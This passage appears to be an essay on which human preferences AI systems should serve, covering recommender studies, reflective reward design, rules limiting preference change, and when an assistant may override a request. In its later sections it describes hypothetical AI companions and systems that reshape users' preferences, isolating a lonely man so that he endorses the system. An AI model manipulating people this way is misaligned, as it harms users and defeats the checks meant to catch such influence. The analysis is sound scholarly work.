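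Yudkowsky named three problems with extrapolating people's wishes. He used *spread* for uncertainty about what someone's extrapolated wishes would be, *muddle* for contradictions among them, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. He wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and to require less agreement to hold back than to act. If people's reflection often leads to different conclusions depending on where it starts, spread could be large for most of the choices they care about. Yudkowsky soon considered the document out of date, and nobody has built such a system.

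Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts from the preferences a person already has. People make many small comparisons in their heads, such as imagining a stomach ache tomorrow and preferring to avoid it. Armstrong proposes a system that collects these comparisons, weights them by strength and combines them. Preferences about preferences, which he calls *meta-preferences*, can then change the weights. Suppose the dieter's wish for cake has a weight of 3 and his wish to be healthy a weight of 2. If his disapproval of his cravings halves their weight, health outweighs cake by 2 to 1.5. If it reduces their weight by only a fifth, cake outweighs health by 2.4 to 2. His disapproval therefore doesn't always decide the outcome, and somebody has to choose how much a wish to be different should change the weights.

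The philosopher Iason Gabriel compared six targets for AI alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). An example helps show how they differ. In January, a woman asks her assistant to discourage her from ordering takeaways after ten at night. At eleven one night in March, she asks it to order a curry.

| Target | What the assistant would probably do |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Order the curry, if the latest instruction counts |
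| Her intentions | Work out whether she has forgotten the rule or means to break it |
| Her revealed preferences | Order it, and suggest another tomorrow |
| Her informed preferences | Ask what she would want if she were thinking clearly and knew the facts |
| Her interests | Whatever is best for her, even if she would disagree |
| Moral values | Either, since the curry harms nobody else |

Informed preferences are the closest to endorsed preferences. Gabriel objects to relying on them alone because a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. He favours values, but people disagree about morality, so he thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral views could endorse on reflection. Those principles might well tell an assistant to let adults decide what they eat.

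### Recommending what people would ideally read

News and video platforms are an easier test case than extrapolated volition, because a designer can ask people what they would like to see. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed 898 people posts of 52 news articles. The participants rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers trained models on these ratings to predict both ratings for new people.

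In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then received a recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen either at random or by the models' predictions of what they would actually want or ideally want. The comparison between actual and ideal recommendations uses the 2,504 participants for whom the two would have differed. Recommendations based on ideal preferences were more likely to be tips on personal finance than a story about a paternity scandal, and the reverse was true of those based on actual preferences.

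| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (7-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (7-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (7-point scale) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service each month | 1.84 | 2.19 |

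Participants would pay about 19 per cent more for the ideal recommendations, although they clicked on and enjoyed them less. A company might therefore recommend the pension advice over the scandal if it measured subscriptions instead of clicks. However, the difference in whether people said they would come back was small, and the study did not check whether they did.

Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who had chosen not to, so the reactions did not come only from keen readers. The researchers found that people who had chosen the article did not react differently in any way that changed the results. But on a real website, the 60 per cent who turned down the worthier article would have gone elsewhere and not benefited from it.

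People's reports that they felt better off are also weak evidence that they were. A man who thinks he ought to know about pensions may feel good about reading three pages on them but never open one. He may have spent only two seconds on his ideal rating, so it might reflect what he thinks a sensible person reads. The experiment is good evidence that one quick question about ideals provides information that clicks don't, but weaker evidence about preferences that people have thought through.

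In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 more time to think. Each participant spent a minute scrolling through eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much they wanted similar ones in an ideal feed. Everyone in the final group had engaged with a kind of low-quality source to which they gave one coin or none. The researchers excluded four people who didn't show this gap, so we can't tell from the study how common it is.

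The participants then designed a feed for an imaginary user, such as a 21-year-old conservative, and explained the values behind it. Their rankings resembled a popularity ranking less than random rankings did. They put more trustworthy sources near the top and kept about as much political variety, which is some evidence against the worry that people would use such control to avoid opposing views.

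But the participants were choosing for somebody else. The researchers designed the task this way so that participants would not be tempted to flatter themselves. People may choose differently for themselves, as when a parent who would never give her son crisps for dinner eats them after he has gone to bed. It is useful to know what people think a feed should contain, but they may not endorse the same feed for themselves.

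### Volitional misalignment

Brown, who described the lawyer who would rather paint, calls the problem with such platforms *volitional misalignment*, in which people act on desires they do not endorse. He thinks recommenders cause it by design, because they learn from clicks and viewing time. A man who stays on a video for twelve seconds may like it, hate it, or have stopped scrolling because someone spoke to him.

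Platforms do not rely on these signals alone. Brown reproduces a simplified ranking formula, which without its penalties for fake accounts and low-quality news is

value = P(like) + 3P(comment) + 10P(share) + 4(expected viewing time) − 10P(clickbait)

Suppose a celebrity clip has probabilities of 0.2 for a like, 0.2 for a comment and 0.1 for a share, and an expected viewing time of 0.5, which together give it 3.8 points. A documentary extract has probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03 for the same actions and a viewing time of 0.4, which give it 2.15. The clip would rank higher, but if the platform thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is clickbait, it loses 3 points and falls to 0.8, below the extract. The penalty counteracts the effect of users' behaviour on the ranking, but it reflects the platform's opinion of clickbait, and a user who loves celebrity clips and sees nothing wrong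 with them has no say in it.

Brown would give users that say. A platform could survey them, let them plug in a filter from another organisation, or let them tell a language model what they want to see. As evidence that people want this kind of help, he cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78 per cent of participants set binding limits on their own screen time without being paid to. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. But he notes that many users ignore the controls they already have.

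Too much control could also stop people from finding out what they want. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting stories and playlists aimed at women attracted to women. If she had chosen everything herself, she might never have asked for them. Brown proposes that the system mention what it has detected and ask whether she would like more of it.

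### Helping people work out what they want

Asking works best when people already have an answer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps people find one. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent pick apples among neighbours who each had an orchard, and decided whether it was behaving respectfully. Participants explained their reactions to a few varied examples. A language model then inferred which features they might be relying on and suggested others to consider, and they said whether these mattered. Finally, participants gave their view of an example on which the system's prediction was uncertain.

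A language model then used the whole conversation to predict how each person would judge new examples. Its accuracy was 68 per cent, while a similar system that collected explanations without the reflective conversation scored 59 per cent. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The reflective system scored 65 per cent and the non-reflective one 53 per cent.

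People had very different ideas of respect. One cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. A single model trained on everyone's judgements did no better than chance, so averaging them would have served nobody well. In the car study, where people agreed more, a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's answers reached 79 per cent, well above the reflective system. Blair and colleagues' system had only six examples from each person and used an old language model, GPT-3.5, so the result is weak evidence of what a newer one could do.

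*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) explains why asking people questions may not be enough. Someone buying her first hiking boots can say what size she takes, but she can't say how deep she wants the treads if she doesn't know that depth affects which ground is safe to walk on. She may know what colour she likes only when she sees it. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, and every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one. People could state a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation.

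In the model that Saracay and colleagues built from these ideas, the shopper already has an ideal item but doesn't yet know most of its features. The assistant can affect which preferences she discovers but can't change them. This is a reasonable simplification for testing shopping assistants, but real sales staff can also change what a shopper wants. An assistant that explained treads at length and never mentioned price might leave her sincerely wanting a boot she can't afford.

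### Whether a system could manufacture endorsement

The same worry applies to the apple study. Participants judged the examples used for scoring after talking to the system, and several said in interviews that its suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. If the system suggests that collecting rubbish is respectful and a participant comes to agree, the system will predict her later judgements better. Some of its nine-point advantage could therefore have come from persuading participants. Blair and colleagues regard the changes as a benefit of reflection, and they may be right, since some participants rejected the suggestions. Comparing the participants' judgements with ones they made before the conversation, or a month after it, would help to show how much the system had persuaded them.

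A recommender can also accidentally change what people endorse. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. The platform chose the posts because of where she lives, but she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and tries to change by spending less time with her conservative relatives. Her resolution is sincere, but it rests on a mistake that a short explanation from the platform would have corrected.

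Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to write rules for systems that change people. One of their rules is that a person must endorse what happened when she looks back from the end. Let τ stand for everything that happened over the period and θ_T for the preferences she has when it finishes. The rule is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is high if she now thinks a readily available alternative would have been better, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer allows. This protects people from systems that satisfy a craving and leave them sorry. A man who had spent a year watching videos he despised would score high on D.

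On its own, however, the rule would reward a system for changing people's preferences so that they endorse what it does. A lonely man might have an AI companion that is always available and always admiring. Over a year, his friends come to seem dull and critical by comparison, and he stops calling them. By the end he has no friends left and says it was the best year of his life. D is close to zero because the companion changed the preferences he uses to judge it.

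Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate limit on influence. At each time *t*, they compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system and under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The distance between the two, Δ(*t*), must never exceed a fixed maximum, and its total over the whole period must also stay within a set limit. The lonely man would have kept his friends without the companion, so if the maximum is low enough, the companion breaks the rule however grateful he is.

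Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on how fast preferences may change. But Δ(*t*) is the whole distance between a person's preferences and where they would have been, so the maximum as written also limits how far they can ever move, however slowly. A man who came to love opera over ten years with an AI's help would exceed it too. Kanwal and Tran allow for this by letting the baseline vary, so that in education one might compare the AI with a human tutor. Opera is then acceptable if a good teacher would have had a similar effect. Much of the moral judgment therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention would be wrong for someone who is addicted.

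The limit can also miss large changes, because it compares only averages. Suppose political views are scored from −1 to 1 and a man would stay at 0 if left alone. A feed equally likely to make him a fanatic at either end would leave his expected score at 0, so Δ would be zero. A designer could fix this by comparing the range of likely outcomes as well as their average.

Another of their rules forbids a system from making a user more mistaken about facts that his preferences depend on. That would stop the companion from lying about his friends, but it might still allow one that told no lies and was easier company than they were.

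Some checks would help, though no formula is likely to catch every case. The man could spend a month without the companion and then say what he thinks of his year. Someone could tell him how it had changed him, and that its owner earns more the longer he talks. He might no longer be grateful after hearing this, whereas a woman who has recovered from anorexia can learn everything about her treatment and still be glad of it. Someone could also have asked him at the start whether he would accept such a change. His earlier answer should not be decisive, because few people at eighteen would approve of everything they will believe at forty, but a change he would have dreaded deserves a closer look.

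Whoever runs these checks should be independent of the system. If its developers train it to get a yes to the question "Are you glad you used this?", it may learn to change people so that they say yes.

### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude AI models to behave. Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires and the goals behind them, respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

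The constitution also treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can then supply it. But if the user has said they want to become a better programmer, doing all their work for them would be a poor way to help. The constitution opposes encouraging people to use Claude more than is good for them.

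OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. In another announcement about the Spec, OpenAI wrote that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". This means working to understand users' goals, giving critical feedback when appropriate, and not steering users with an agenda. An October 2025 revision added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

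In most conversations the two approaches would lead to the same behaviour. They might differ for a widower who talks to an assistant for three hours every night and says he is content. An assistant that leaves the decision to him could mention a chess club and then carry on talking. An assistant that follows what he would endorse on reflection has to guess what that is, and its developer earns money if it guesses another three hours. To make the guess less self-serving, the developer could ask heavy users some months later whether they were glad they had spent the time.

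Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### Other candidates for the target

Some researchers would aim at something other than endorsed preferences. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin considered the brain's own reward function as a target. The idea has some appeal because people learn many of their desires from reward signals, and this learning can go wrong. A woman might work for ten years towards a promotion, endorse the goal whenever she thinks about it, and be miserable within a month of getting it. A system that served her reward function would have had a reason to warn her.

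If the dieter's hunger conflicts with his judgement, this system would do whatever brought him the most reward over time. It need not give him cake, because illness is unpleasant and, if Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, pride in keeping to a diet is rewarding too. But the easiest way to satisfy his wish for approval might be a machine that constantly praises him. Butlin concluded that there is some reason to think an AI with this target would help people lead good lives, but that this is very uncertain because psychologists have not settled what the human reward function is.

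Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay's *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017) also proposes a starting point, this one based on evolution. It argues that human values come from three sources: the emotional systems people share with other mammals, human intelligence, and thousands of years of culture. A system that assumed people care about their children, play and safety would have a sensible first guess about a stranger's values. It could also dismiss the theory that a dieter secretly wants to be ill, which his behaviour alone could never rule out. But evolution also left people with jealousy and a desire for revenge, and knowing why hunger evolved does not settle whether the dieter would rather resist it. Evolutionary psychology seems more useful as evidence about what people value than as a target for an AI.

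Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) lies between these views and the argument for endorsed preferences. Sotala suggests that values are mental representations that have acquired an emotional charge because the brain has learned to associate them with reward. The charge depends on context, so "cheesecake" may feel very different at breakfast than at ten at night. The account explains how someone can come to love honesty, for which no simple drive exists, and why a system would need to share people's concepts. If a woman values home cooking, whether a meal made by her kitchen robot counts depends on what home cooking has come to mean to her. The account describes values well, but it leaves open which should prevail when "cheesecake" and "health" both feel good. A designer could add that the person's reflective judgement decides.

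Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues depart further from the usual approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences are a poor foundation because people construct them from values, norms and reasons, and a ranking of outcomes leaves most of this out. They propose that an AI should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. On this view, the right response to the dieter's request at ten o'clock depends on the AI's role. A shopping assistant should order the cheesecake, as a waiter would bring it, while an AI dietitian should first ask about his diet.

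This is a good answer for systems with a definite job. It works less well for a general assistant, which may act as a waiter, a dietitian and a friend in the same conversation. People could also agree on bad norms, as everyone did in Huck's town. The theory does leave room for endorsement, since the dieter's decision to consult a dietitian gives some indication of which desires he wants to encourage.

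### Acting against a present request

A remaining question is when a system may act on what someone endorses rather than what he is asking for now. John Stuart Mill discussed an easy case in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Like Fred with his boxes, the man lacks a fact. An assistant usually has time to warn the person, and should then let him decide.

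Deciding whether to override someone's wishes is harder when the person knows the facts. In Britain, people who gamble online can use GAMSTOP to ban themselves from licensed websites for at least six months. GAMSTOP won't lift the ban early, even if a gambler insists that he has changed his mind. Few people think this wrongs him, since he asked for the ban and knew the terms. If he had only told a friend that he gambled too much, and the friend had blocked his bank card, he could reasonably object.

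An assistant should therefore be much readier to hold people to restrictions they requested than to ones it thinks they would endorse. The woman who wants a curry at eleven asked in January to be discouraged from ordering takeaways, so the assistant can remind her of that, but refusing to order would go beyond her request. If she had never mentioned takeaways and the assistant had inferred from her sighs that she regretted them, it might raise the subject one afternoon, but it should still order the curry.

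How far the assistant should go also depends on how sure it is that she still endorses her rule. Suppose it can either delay the order briefly or block it. If she still endorses the rule, she loses 5 points when she orders a curry she regrets. A delay prevents two in five of these orders, so it saves her 2 points on average, while a block saves all 5. If she has changed her mind, she loses 1 point in annoyance from a delay and 10 points from a block. Let *p* be the probability that she still endorses the rule. A delay is worthwhile when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one third. A block is worthwhile when 5*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two thirds, but it does better than the delay only when *p* is above three quarters, so an assistant that is unsure should prefer the milder measure.

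The calculation treats being overruled as just one more harm to weigh, and many people would object to that. A woman who may choose only when a machine predicts she will choose well has little control over her life. She should be able to end any restriction on choices that mainly affect herself, even if her reasons seem poor. The assistant can insist on stronger protection when a mistake would be serious and permanent and there are signs that illness or intoxication prompted the request, as with the girl who wants help to stop eating.

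She needs a way to end the rule that is hard to use when she is just hungry. A delay might work, since the dieter in Ainslie's example preferred the dessert only during the last six hours before the meal. The assistant could agree with her in advance that any change to the rule takes effect the following day. If she asks at eleven at night with a menu open, the rule stands until the next day. If she asks on Sunday morning and explains that she has started working late and that curry with her colleagues is the best part of her week, the assistant should drop the rule and stop reminding her.
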